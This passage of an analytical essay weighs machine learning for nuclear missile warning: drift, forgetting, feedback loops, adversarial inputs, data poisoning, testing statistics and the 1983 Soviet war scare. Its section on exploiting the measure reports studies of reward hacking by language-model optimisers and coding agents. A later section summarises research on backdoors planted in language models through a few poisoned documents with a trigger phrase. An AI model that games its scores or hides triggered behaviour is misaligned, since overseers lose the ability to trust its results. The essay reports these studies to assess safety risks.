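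A missile classifier picks a label instead of forecasting a number, so it is not pulled towards the average in this way. But its overall detection rate can still hide a failure to detect rare missiles. If one type accounts for one launch in a thousand, missing every one of them lowers the overall rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The result for separate oceans suggests that a program could learn about one country's missiles from another's if they burn and fly alike. It also suggests that space launches might be poor training data, however bright they are.

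### Exploiting the measure

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task any better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system in which a language model looked for defects and an automated judge graded the model's explanations. An optimiser rewrote the model's instructions so that it used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were correct did not change.

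The problem can get worse as optimisation continues. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that coding agents built on three models, including GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, exploited the measure in roughly 70% to 84% of cases when asked to speed up small programs. The gap between measured and real performance widened as the agents took more steps. Most of the real improvement seems to have come early, with the agents increasingly exploiting loopholes afterwards.

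Self-optimisation does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent. The researchers kept the score the agent worked towards separate from the grade that decided which rewrites to keep. On a family of tasks that did not count towards the grade, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for a late version. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

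These experiments apply only loosely to a missile classifier, which writes neither code nor explanations and has far fewer ways to cheat. But an optimiser could still exploit the scoring by changing ordinary settings, such as how many images to wait for. If the score counts only whether the final label is right, waiting for more images will usually raise it. If an image arrives every ten seconds, waiting for ten more takes 100 seconds, a sixth of the ten minutes that a president might have at most.

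Training data can contain loopholes too. If nearly all the long-range missiles in the data were launched from known test sites, a program could score very well by relying on the launch site alone. It might then misclassify a missile launched from an operational silo. Testing the program on launches from other sites would expose the problem, but only if the engineers thought to do it.

### When missiles or sensors change

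Leaving the program alone also has risks. In the worked example, suppose an enemy fields a missile with a fainter plume, whose scores average 4.5 instead of 6. With the threshold still at 4, detection falls to 69%, as it did when the threshold rose to 5.5. Or suppose a more sensitive satellite adds 1 to every noise score. False alarms then rise to 1.35 in 1,000 looks, as they did when the threshold dropped to 3. Engineers use the term drift for changes in the data that leave a program's fixed settings out of date.

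*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares ways to keep a classifier at a promised level of reliability while its data change. The options include freezing it, retraining it on a schedule, retraining it when an alarm detects a change, and recalculating its confidence threshold for each new window of data. When the change was harmful and people could review more cases, recalculating the threshold reached the promised level more often than any form of retraining. In one data stream, however, even the best option fell short in 37% of the windows after the change. The paper concludes that a harmful change of that size needs a human decision about the model.

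A missile classifier would have much the same problem with a new type of missile, and would have fewer labelled examples to recalculate from. A warning centre can also do fewer extra reviews, because each one takes time during a possible attack.

Some changes in the data harm a model and others do not, and it is hard to tell which are harmful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a method that looks for disagreement between predictive models and needs no correct answers for the new data. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records. A warning centre could run this kind of check on ordinary tracks every day, but it could not use them to confirm how the program would handle an attack.

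Updating a warning system to use a new sensor can also do damage. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines a hospital model that flags the 20% of visits with the highest risk scores. An update let the model use laboratory results, which only some patients had. Among patients who were later admitted, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group for those without results, but rose for those with them.

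Keeping the original model and adding a separate term for laboratory results did not solve this. Patients without results kept their order relative to each other, but patients with results moved past them on the list. Changing how the hospital drew up the list worked better than changing the model. Warning crews would face the same problem if their software showed a fixed number of tracks. A missile that only an old satellite had detected could drop below the cut-off because newer satellites supplied more data about harmless objects. Tracks do not compete in this way if the software applies a threshold to each one separately.

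### Losing old skills

A program that learns new examples can get worse at old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The most relevant experiment comes from computer security. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) studied programs that screen alerts raised by other detectors, much as the Space Force's false-track program screens missile tracks. The experiment replayed about 845,000 alerts in order, 16,077 of them important, and compared three versions of one program that all started with the same settings.

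| | Frozen | Self-updating | Self-updating with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important alerts found | 5,805 | 6,477 | 5,805 |
| Found by the frozen version but now lost | None | 2,328 | None |
| Missed by the frozen version but now found | None | 3,000 | None |
| False positives | 1,400 | 3,517 | 1,400 |
| Labels requested from people | None | 2,000 | 3,550 |

Updating raised the overall detection rate from 36% to 40%, but the updated program could no longer find 40% of what the frozen one could. Each update used only the newest labelled alerts, so nothing in the training preserved the program's earlier abilities. Detection fell from 52% to 47% for kinds of alert present in the original training data and rose from 18% to 32% for new kinds.

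The version with a check tested each proposed update on stored examples and rejected it if detection fell or false positives rose. It rejected all 71 proposed updates. On the complete data set, which was ten times larger, it accepted one of 511. That update found another 1,935 important alerts without losing any or adding false positives, but people had to provide 25,550 labels for the process. A check does not guarantee safety, since on another stream the system lost two old detections despite it.

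On two smaller streams, updating reduced false positives from 14 to 11 and from 6 to 5 without losing any detections. In the same study, a different type of detector, an isolation forest, raised few false alarms but found none of the important alerts in three of the four streams.

This experiment transfers better to missile warning than the weather and coding ones, because the program is a narrow classifier that sorts tracks or alerts into two groups. Ndichu and Ozawa supplied every requested label immediately and without error, which a warning centre could not count on. However, the task would be easier in a warning centre because there are far fewer kinds of missile than of computer alert, and engineers could keep examples of every kind.

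Keeping old examples and mixing them into later training is a standard remedy for forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applies it to infrared detection of drones, where larger targets can dominate each update at the expense of small ones. The method stores 300 old examples chosen from four size groups, so that every group continues to influence training.

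Another option is to retrain from scratch on all the data, old and new. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which tests 18 learning methods on 54 radar signals, objects that this takes too much computing power at large scale and that the old data may not be available. Neither objection seems strong for missile warning, because a government can afford the computing power and has good reason to keep its launch records.

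### Learning from its own warnings

A system's score depends on who decides which answers are correct. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compares two sets of labels for the same computer-security data. Under one set, 94% of a detector's alarms were correct, while under the other, fewer than 0.1% of the same alarms were. When a program influences its own labels, its score can therefore be misleading.

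If a screening program hides every track it classifies as false, officers will label only the tracks they see. In the worked example with a threshold of 5.5, the program would show 69 of 100 real missiles and hide 31. Officers would correctly label the 69 as real, and nobody would label the rest. The detection rate calculated from those labels would be 100%, and retraining on them would teach the program to treat the hidden missiles as noise. This is why it matters whether the Space Force's software removes doubtful tracks or only marks them.

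Security companies already feed confirmed false alarms back into their detectors. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* warns of "suppression drift", in which such feedback silences more and more alerts. According to the survey, the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed results back that avoids this drift.

Officers could check a random sample of the hidden tracks, but the sample would probably miss rare errors. If the program hides 5,000 tracks a month and five are real, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a real one. Comparing all hidden tracks with other evidence, such as radar data or announced launches, would work better.

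A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a high risk of death, which leads doctors to intervene. If the patient survives, the prediction looks wrong. Similarly, a correct warning that an enemy is preparing to attack might lead to a visible alert that deters the attack, and the warning would then be recorded as a false alarm. This affects forecasts much more than launch detection, because an alert cannot deter an attack once the missiles are in flight.

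*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives some theoretical grounds for thinking that retraining can still settle on something useful, even when the model strongly influences its data, if part of what it predicts does not depend on the model. Whether a missile was launched does not depend on the warning model, but that information has to reach the training data, and it won't if nobody checks the hidden tracks.

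Self-influence is most extreme when a program adapts in operation using its own predictions instead of outside labels. Experiments on image classifiers give mixed results. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three such methods through 256 batches of distorted images without resetting them, and none collapsed. One method scored 74.4% on a type of distortion early on and 76.4% when that distortion returned 160 batches later.

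*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found much less stability over longer periods. On a hard stream of images, one version of its method remained stable, but another that differed only in the order of two calculations ended at 0.69% accuracy. Resetting a model to an earlier state helped, even when a mistaken alarm triggered the reset.

The same study explains why collapse is hard to detect. If a model keeps giving the same answer, it may have collapsed, or the world may really have been that uniform, and there is no way to tell which without outside labels. The same problem applies to a nuclear warning program that has reported "no attack" every day for ten years. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes a test that resembles peacetime, a long stream in which 950 of the 1,000 types of object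 never appear. Errors have more chance to build up in such a stream than in the 256 batches, where the distortions kept changing.

### Frozen or updating

One possible response to these failures is never to change a warning program once it works. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, go further and recommend keeping machine learning out of nuclear command and nuclear surveillance altogether. They argue that developers can examine rules written by people much more closely than learned behaviour, and that learning gives attackers new ways to attack the system. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), the SIPRI volume that includes their essay, warns in its summary that learning systems can fail badly in conditions only slightly different from those they were trained on.

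That warning is also the best argument against freezing a model permanently, because conditions will change whatever the engineers do. The United States is replacing its warning satellites, and a rival can alter its missiles' plumes or decoys. Written rules go out of date too. Evidence from medicine supports regular updates. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes simulations in which retrained models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, outperformed unchanged ones after events such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

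The choice is therefore mostly about how to update. With offline retraining, engineers can check which launches a new version would start to detect or start to miss before they release it, and they can keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. The medical review also reports that retraining on the full history was more robust than small updates based only on recent data. However, a reviewed release might take weeks or months, and until then the program stays weak on whatever has changed.

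Updating a system while it operates removes most of that delay, but it is hard to find a case in nuclear warning that justifies the risk. Countries usually test a long-range missile several times before they deploy it, which gives engineers time to retrain the system. Sunlight and clouds change within minutes, but thresholds that adjust by a fixed formula already handle those changes. The case is stronger in a regional war where new missile variants appear every week, but fast retraining with a brief human review might be enough even then.

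A program that tried to learn during a nuclear attack would have almost no trustworthy labels to learn from, even if unfamiliar decoys or jamming seemed to require it to adapt within minutes. Nobody could confirm which objects were warheads until they landed, so the program would be training on its own guesses, and perhaps on false examples that the enemy had supplied. It would also be changing when officers most needed to know how it behaves.

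Some small parts of a warning system could still update themselves fairly safely. A record of how each pixel normally behaves is a good candidate, because it can be checked against new images every few seconds and engineers can limit how much it changes in a day. The rule for classifying an object as a missile is not regularly tested against an attack, so the case for keeping it fixed between reviewed releases is much stronger.

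## Deception and testing of learning systems

A review before each release catches only the faults that reviewers think to look for, and an adversary may be trying to create others. An adversary can alter what the sensors pick up, feed them false signals or corrupt the data that a program learns from. Even without an adversary, reviewers have to decide how much testing is enough for a system that has never encountered the event it is meant to detect.

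### Altered inputs

An altered input, or adversarial example, is an object or image changed to make a classifier mislabel it. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes experiments in which image classifiers labelled a school bus as an ostrich and a model turtle as a rifle, after changes that people could hardly see. These changes work because a classifier adds up small contributions from many pixels. If someone shifts 10,000 pixels so that each adds a thousandth of a point to the score, no single pixel looks odd, but the score rises by ten points.

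An attacker is unlikely to be able to edit the images inside a military satellite, so experiments that change a physical object are more relevant. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes a cold patch that defeats infrared pedestrian detectors. The patch uses one pattern that is meant to work across different people, poses and scenes, and it succeeded in 92.59% of real-world trials.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated radar reflectors on and around a military vehicle. With four reflectors in computed positions, the classifier misidentified the vehicle 69.1% of the time, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle. With reflectors in random positions, the rate was only 7.4%, so most of the effect comes from weaknesses in the classifier rather than the extra clutter. When the attacker knew the angle exactly, the rate reached 99.2%. Nobody is known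 to have demonstrated such an attack physically.

Neither result carries over easily to a missile with its engines burning. A pedestrian or a tank usually fills many pixels, but a missile seen from high orbit is a dot, so an attacker can alter only its brightness, colour and movement. The plume is also extremely bright, and changing it means changing the engine or the fuel. Altered inputs seem a greater threat to the detection of cruise missiles, and to the later phase of a ballistic missile's flight, when radars have to distinguish cool warheads from decoys.

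### False signals and poisoned data

A false signal imitates what a sensor looks for. A transmitter might return fake radar echoes, for example, and the classifier would read the signal correctly but report an object that wasn't there. In 1979 simulated attack data reached NORAD's live displays by accident, and an intruder who inserted such data on purpose would cause the same problem. The defence is to check where data came from. Dual phenomenology also helps, because a deceiver has to fake heat and radar echoes separately and make them match. It helps much less if both sets of data pass through one computer that the deceiver has entered.

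Poisoning means corrupting the data a program learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text that included poisoned documents. The models wrote normally unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, which made them produce gibberish. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to create it in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In related experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

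For missile warning, the finding that extra clean data did not dilute the poison matters more than the figure of 250. Language models learn from web pages that outsiders can edit, whereas launch data come from a government's own sensors. Analysts could also examine each of the roughly 6,000 launches that American sensors record in a year, but nobody could examine all 260 billion words and word fragments used to train the largest model.

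Simulators and suppliers are easier targets. Avin and Amadae suggest that a state might try to supply components for its rival's military systems, and they list simulators among the supporting systems that need protection. A corrupted simulator would be especially harmful because it could generate both a learning system's training data on mass attacks and the tests of that system.

### Teaching a system slowly

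A rival can supply training data without breaking into any system, because every missile it tests is a genuine example. Engineers who retrain a program between releases have a chance to notice an odd series of tests. But a program that learns in operation updates immediately after each test, so a rival can gradually shift what the program treats as normal.

Suppose a program keeps a running average of the activity at a missile base and alerts its operators when a new reading is more than 5 units above that average. Each day it moves the average 1% of the way towards the latest reading. A sudden jump of 50 units would trigger an alert. But a rival that keeps every reading just under 5 units above the average raises the average by almost 0.05 units a day. After about 900 days the average is 45 units higher, and a reading 50 units above the original level no longer triggers an alert. Comparing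 readings with the original average would expose the change, but it would also flag any genuine long-term growth at the base.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analysed data poisoning attacks and traced them to learning from unverified data. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) proved a limit for a family of methods that restrict how far each new batch of data can move a model. If an attacker can shift a constant share of the batches, in some cases no such restriction guarantees that the model settles on the right answer. The poisoned data is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the world, so a restriction tight enough to block it also blocks legitimate learning. Rare attacks, however large, are easier to stop because comparing consecutive updates can reveal them.

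Many standard defences against data poisoning discard outliers, assuming that only a small part of the data is bad. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that these defences do not suit models that learn from a sequence of batches. For instance, if a batch consisted of one country's ten latest missile tests, that country would have chosen all the data in it. Programs that adapt using their own predictions, without labels, are also vulnerable. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites studies in which a few malicious inputs substantially degraded such programs.

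Evidence from industrial plants is more reassuring. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied a detector that learns a plant's normal sensor readings and regularly retrains on new ones. Their simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detector and gradually fed it false readings. This poisoning worked for only a few types and sizes of attack. In tests on a widely used set of real plant data, the detector withstood it for all ten relevant attacks.

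One likely reason is that readings in a plant depend on each other, so a false water level also has to match the readings from the pumps and valves. A warning program that considers brightness, speed and radar track together might gain similar protection against faked data. It would gain less against a rival that influences what it learns by launching real missiles, since the readings from those launches would be consistent anyway.

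An adversary can gradually teach people, as well as learning systems, to treat preparations for an attack as routine. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

### Who would gain

Most of these attacks require knowledge that a rival is unlikely to have. The attackers in the plant experiments and the main radar experiments knew the model they were trying to fool. When Lemeire and colleagues worked out reflector positions using one classifier and tried them on others, the success rate varied widely. A rival cannot practise on a secret warning system or easily find out whether a trial deception worked. A leader who relied on an untested deception to hide a first strike would risk nuclear retaliation, although false confidence in the deception would itself be dangerous.

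A state has an obvious motive to hide an attack but gains little by faking one, because an enemy that believes it is under attack may fire back. A third party might want to provoke that response. Cold War strategists called a war between nuclear powers that someone else sets off a "catalytic war". Imitating many hot missile plumes and matching radar tracks would be very hard, so a third party would more likely try to break into the warning system's computers. A state could still use minor false alarms before a real attack, because a long run of them might lead crews to distrust the system or lead a self-optimising program to raise its alarm threshold.

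Tampering can be dangerous even when it fails. Tamburrini notes that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Avin and Amadae warn that an intruder who targets one for purely conventional purposes could therefore appear to be attacking the nuclear system.

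### How much a clean record proves

Testing has to show that a system rarely fails, and for rare failures that takes a very long time. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

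Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, 3 ÷ *n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no failures. The rule is a shortcut for the calculation that gave the 3.5% limit on missed tracks in the Space Force's trial.

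The rule also applies to years of operation. One false alarm a decade is 0.1 a year, so showing that a system has a lower rate takes 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 years without a false alarm, or about 47 years if one occurs. Ten years without a false alarm is weak evidence, because a system that averages one a decade has a 37% chance of having none in any given decade.

An update weakens the claim of past running to cover the new version. If engineers count only the running time of the current version, the rule of three gives these bounds:

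| Time the current version has run without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on its false alarms |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 a decade |
| 3 years | 1 a year |
| 1 month | 3 a month |
| 1 day | 3 a day |

A program that updates itself every night never gets beyond the last row.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than a human driver, and notes that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise calls for test evidence from the same version of the software. For machine learning, it says evidence from earlier versions is probably unusable because engineers cannot explain how the model works.

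Discarding all the old evidence may be too strict. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues developed a cautious way to use an old system's record when judging its replacement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and under the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

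At that rate, 30 clean years with an old warning program would count as 3.6 years with the new one. But in the car example the software stayed the same, and the 90% would be hard to justify for a learned model because an update can erase old skills.

The trials also have to be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Warning systems do have correlated failures. In 1983, the same sunlight probably caused all five false launch reports. A log that counts errors without separating false alarms from misses can also mislead assessors, even those who try to use it cautiously, according to Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical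 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

The miss rate is even harder to bound. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks requires about 300 attacks, all of them detected. American sensors record 300 launches in less than three weeks, but tests of long-range missiles are rare. At ten tests a year, collecting 300 would take 30 years.

### What simulation and replay can add

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* is a paper by Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA on software whose failure could be fatal. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing can be sped up enough to help only if the system rarely receives inputs in normal use and can process them quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test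 takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls to 1.3 years.

Missile warning could benefit from faster, simulated testing. At one image every ten seconds, 30 years of operation produces about 95 million images, and a computer that processed 100 a second would finish in 11 days. But the result applies only to the simulated sky. A simulator that omits the moon, for example, cannot show whether the moon would cause a false alarm. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. Engineers can use it to test how a system handles faint plumes, failing sensors, overlapping launches and deliberate deception without waiting for them to happen.

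Replaying recorded data partly solves this problem, because the real sky contains things that nobody thought to simulate. If a government has kept 20 years of raw images, engineers can run every new version through the whole archive. If a version raised no false alarms, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 false alarms a decade, so old data can still provide some evidence about an updated system.

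Replaying archived recordings is an independent test of a new version only if engineers have not already adjusted the program until it raised no false alarms on them. The recordings also come from older satellites. Even so, replay is probably the best available evidence of a new version's false-alarm rate.

### What each safeguard catches

Freezing a release lets evidence build up for one version and prevents an adversary from slowly teaching the system until the next release. It does not help when missiles or sensors change, and it preserves the effects of any poisoned training data. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can fail to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

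Engineers can also run a new version silently beside the old one, so that it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. This reveals false alarms that current conditions cause, and engineers can investigate each disagreement between the two versions. A silent version is easier to score because it cannot change the outcome it predicts. In a car, as Salako and Muhammad explain, a safe outcome after automatic braking does not show that braking was necessary. But six months without a false alarm only rule out rates above six a year, and comparing the two versions does not reveal mistakes they share.

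An alarm for unfamiliar inputs warns operators when new data differ from what the program learned. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested three types of alarm by gradually corrupting the sensor readings of four simulated robots. The alarms rarely went off below a certain rate of corruption and nearly always did above it. One unstable robot could fall after about 25 steps, before the alarm had the roughly 50 steps of data it needed. No alarm detected errors that swung back and forth. This may be partly because the swings never grew, whereas the steady errors accumulated for up to 700 steps.

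A real mass nuclear attack would be unlike anything the sensors had recorded, so it could set off an alarm for unfamiliar data just as an unusual reflection would. Officers would learn that the classifier was less reliable than usual, but not whether an attack was under way.

A program's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Checking calibration can expose a program that routinely overstates its confidence. By the rule of three, confirming that a program's "99%" answers are that reliable takes about 300 such answers without an error, which is feasible for ordinary tracks but not for attacks. Calibration on ordinary tracks also offers little protection against an attacker who designs an input to produce a confident wrong answer.

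A separate rule-based channel would not share a learned model's poisoned data or training faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that a self-driving car's simpler backup functions, such as coming to a safe stop, could avoid machine learning so that engineers could verify them by conventional methods. A warning centre could similarly keep a simple program that checks for a strong heat signature and a ballistic path. Requiring both channels to agree before issuing a warning would reduce false alarms but increase missed launches, while letting either channel warn alone would do the opposite.

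The two channels would still use the same sensors, so sunlit clouds might fool both. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates. Engineers face the same problem with two sensors.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, limits the damage from a bad update once somebody notices the problem. It therefore works well when an update causes a sudden flood of false tracks, but poorly when the system stops detecting a rare missile. If an adversary has misled the system gradually, engineers might not know which earlier version was still sound. The old version may also be unable to read data from a new satellite, so rollback is dependable only if crews keep that version working and practise the switch.

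Engineers also need to look for ways to make the software and its operators fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends simulated attacks on both together, and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Hruby and Miller want rigorous tests against poisoning and spoofing before deployment and continuous checks afterwards, though in 2021 they considered methods for testing AI to be at a very early stage. Tamburrini warns that human checks may use up the minutes that faster software was supposed to save.

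### What aviation regulators accept

Civil aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot prove that software is this safe, so they have long accepted evidence of careful development, such as written requirements with tests for each one. This approach suits learned models poorly because engineers cannot identify which part of a model meets a given requirement.

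The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train in advance and freeze before approval, but not models that learn in operation. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training data represent them. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use.

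Regulators have accepted optimised software on similar terms. ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions, gives advice that a computer calculated by minimising a weighted sum of collisions and unnecessary alerts, much like the simple objective for a missile-warning program. Its developers stored the results in a table that does not change in flight. They could also base their simulations on recordings of a great many real aircraft encounters, but no government has comparable data on nuclear attacks.

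## Attack forecasts and advice to leaders

Engineers can test launch-detection software on real launches, although few of them resemble an attack. They have no comparable cases for testing strategic warning, the judgement that an adversary is preparing to attack, because no nuclear-armed state has ever carried out a nuclear strike on another. Intelligence services have still tried to automate parts of strategic warning. Mistakes in that judgement matter even when no missile has been launched, because a leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe the next alarm.

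### The KGB's computer model

The best-known attempt to forecast an attack was Soviet. Most public details come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified it in 2015 with many passages removed. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it did not have the KGB's files, so its account of Soviet software is second-hand.

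The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, developed the model in the 1970s and started using it in 1979. The model's name, VRYaN, came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget and the workforce. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results monthly.

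The model fixed American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. Soviet experts thought that a rating of 60 was safe and that 70 would give a desirable margin. If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

The formula is not public, but any rating of this kind depends heavily on its weights. In an invented version that covers only steel and computing, Soviet output might be 120% of the American level in steel and 10% in computing. With equal weights, the Soviet rating is 65, which counts as safe. If computing has three times the weight of steel, the rating is 37.5, which is below the danger line, although neither country's output has changed.

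More seriously, the model measured strength, but the KGB wanted to know about American intentions. Its analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. On that assumption, a bad Soviet harvest could raise the estimated risk of war, and a sincere American decision never to strike first would not lower it. Nobody could check the danger line against events either, because no attack had ever happened.

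The model's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. A partly redacted passage refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the model, and it apparently had no link to military operational plans. Board members suspected that a numerical rating appealed to the top leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

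American simulations that approximated VRYaN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The model's pessimistic assessment of Soviet strength may therefore have been roughly right, although the KGB was wrong about what the United States would do with its advantage.

### Agents who had to find signs of attack

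In spring 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war, and he made intelligence on a possible surprise attack their highest priority. Historians usually call this worldwide collection effort RYaN, though the board uses one name for both the effort and the computer model.

A new KGB institute had only until November to set the first intelligence requirements, and some officers in the field thought the requirements were poor because they were rushed. The institute asked for NATO's war plans and signs of mobilisation. It also asked for movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because it thought rich people with inside knowledge would move their valuables before a war.

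In February 1983 headquarters ordered its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The rule was sensible in principle, because a report of "nothing found" shows that somebody looked, but it seems to have worked badly in London. None of the political officers there who concentrated on RYaN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They felt that their office was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands.

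This was a human feedback loop in which headquarters asked for signs of attack, its officers supplied them, and the signs then seemed to justify the request. Better analysis in Moscow would not have solved the problem, because the officers apparently left their doubts out of their reports. A machine-learning system trained on those reports would have learned what the officers in London thought their superiors in Moscow wanted to hear.

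The United States may have added to the bad data. The FBI told the board that American agencies running double agents had sometimes handed over material that a reader could take as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

Many weak signs can also look like strong evidence when they are combined. Suppose a collection effort finds 100 signs, each 10% more likely before an attack than at other times (a likelihood ratio of 1.1). A program that treats the signs as independent multiplies their ratios and gets about 14,000, nearly four times the ratio of about 3,600 for a single good sensor in the earlier worked example. If one military exercise caused all 100 signs, their true combined ratio could be little more than 1.1.

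### How close the war scare came to war

An exercise of that kind, Able Archer 83, began on 7 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov judged a satellite alarm to be false. NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons every year, but that year's exercise used new procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

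Soviet forces reacted on a scale that the board called unparalleled. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November Soviet air units suspended all other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The alert evidently ended by 11 November.

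American intelligence agencies at first doubted that the Soviet fear of war was real. In two 1984 estimates, they stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet statements as propaganda. The board later disagreed, concluding that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the board's report released, considers the report proof that the war scare was real. The Archive also quotes a description of the debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". President Reagan wondered at the time whether the Soviets were simply scared, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published.

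The evidence that the Soviet Union feared an attack is much stronger than the evidence that it came close to launching one. It moved nuclear weapons, and commanders ordered much of the activity to be kept secret, which would be odd if the aim were propaganda. But American agencies did not detect the large-scale mobilisation that analysts expected to see before a Soviet attack on NATO. The board doubted that the agencies would have detected as many signs as they expected, but it also conceded that the depth of Soviet concern is "difficult to gauge". The evidence that the VRYaN computer model triggered the alert is weaker still. The model's rating had not fallen to the danger line even in 1984, and the board does not claim that a VRYaN result was the trigger.

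American officers running the exercise did not respond to the Soviet alert with one of their own. The board thought the officers had made the right decision, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". A matching alert would have given RYaN's collectors a genuine sign to report.

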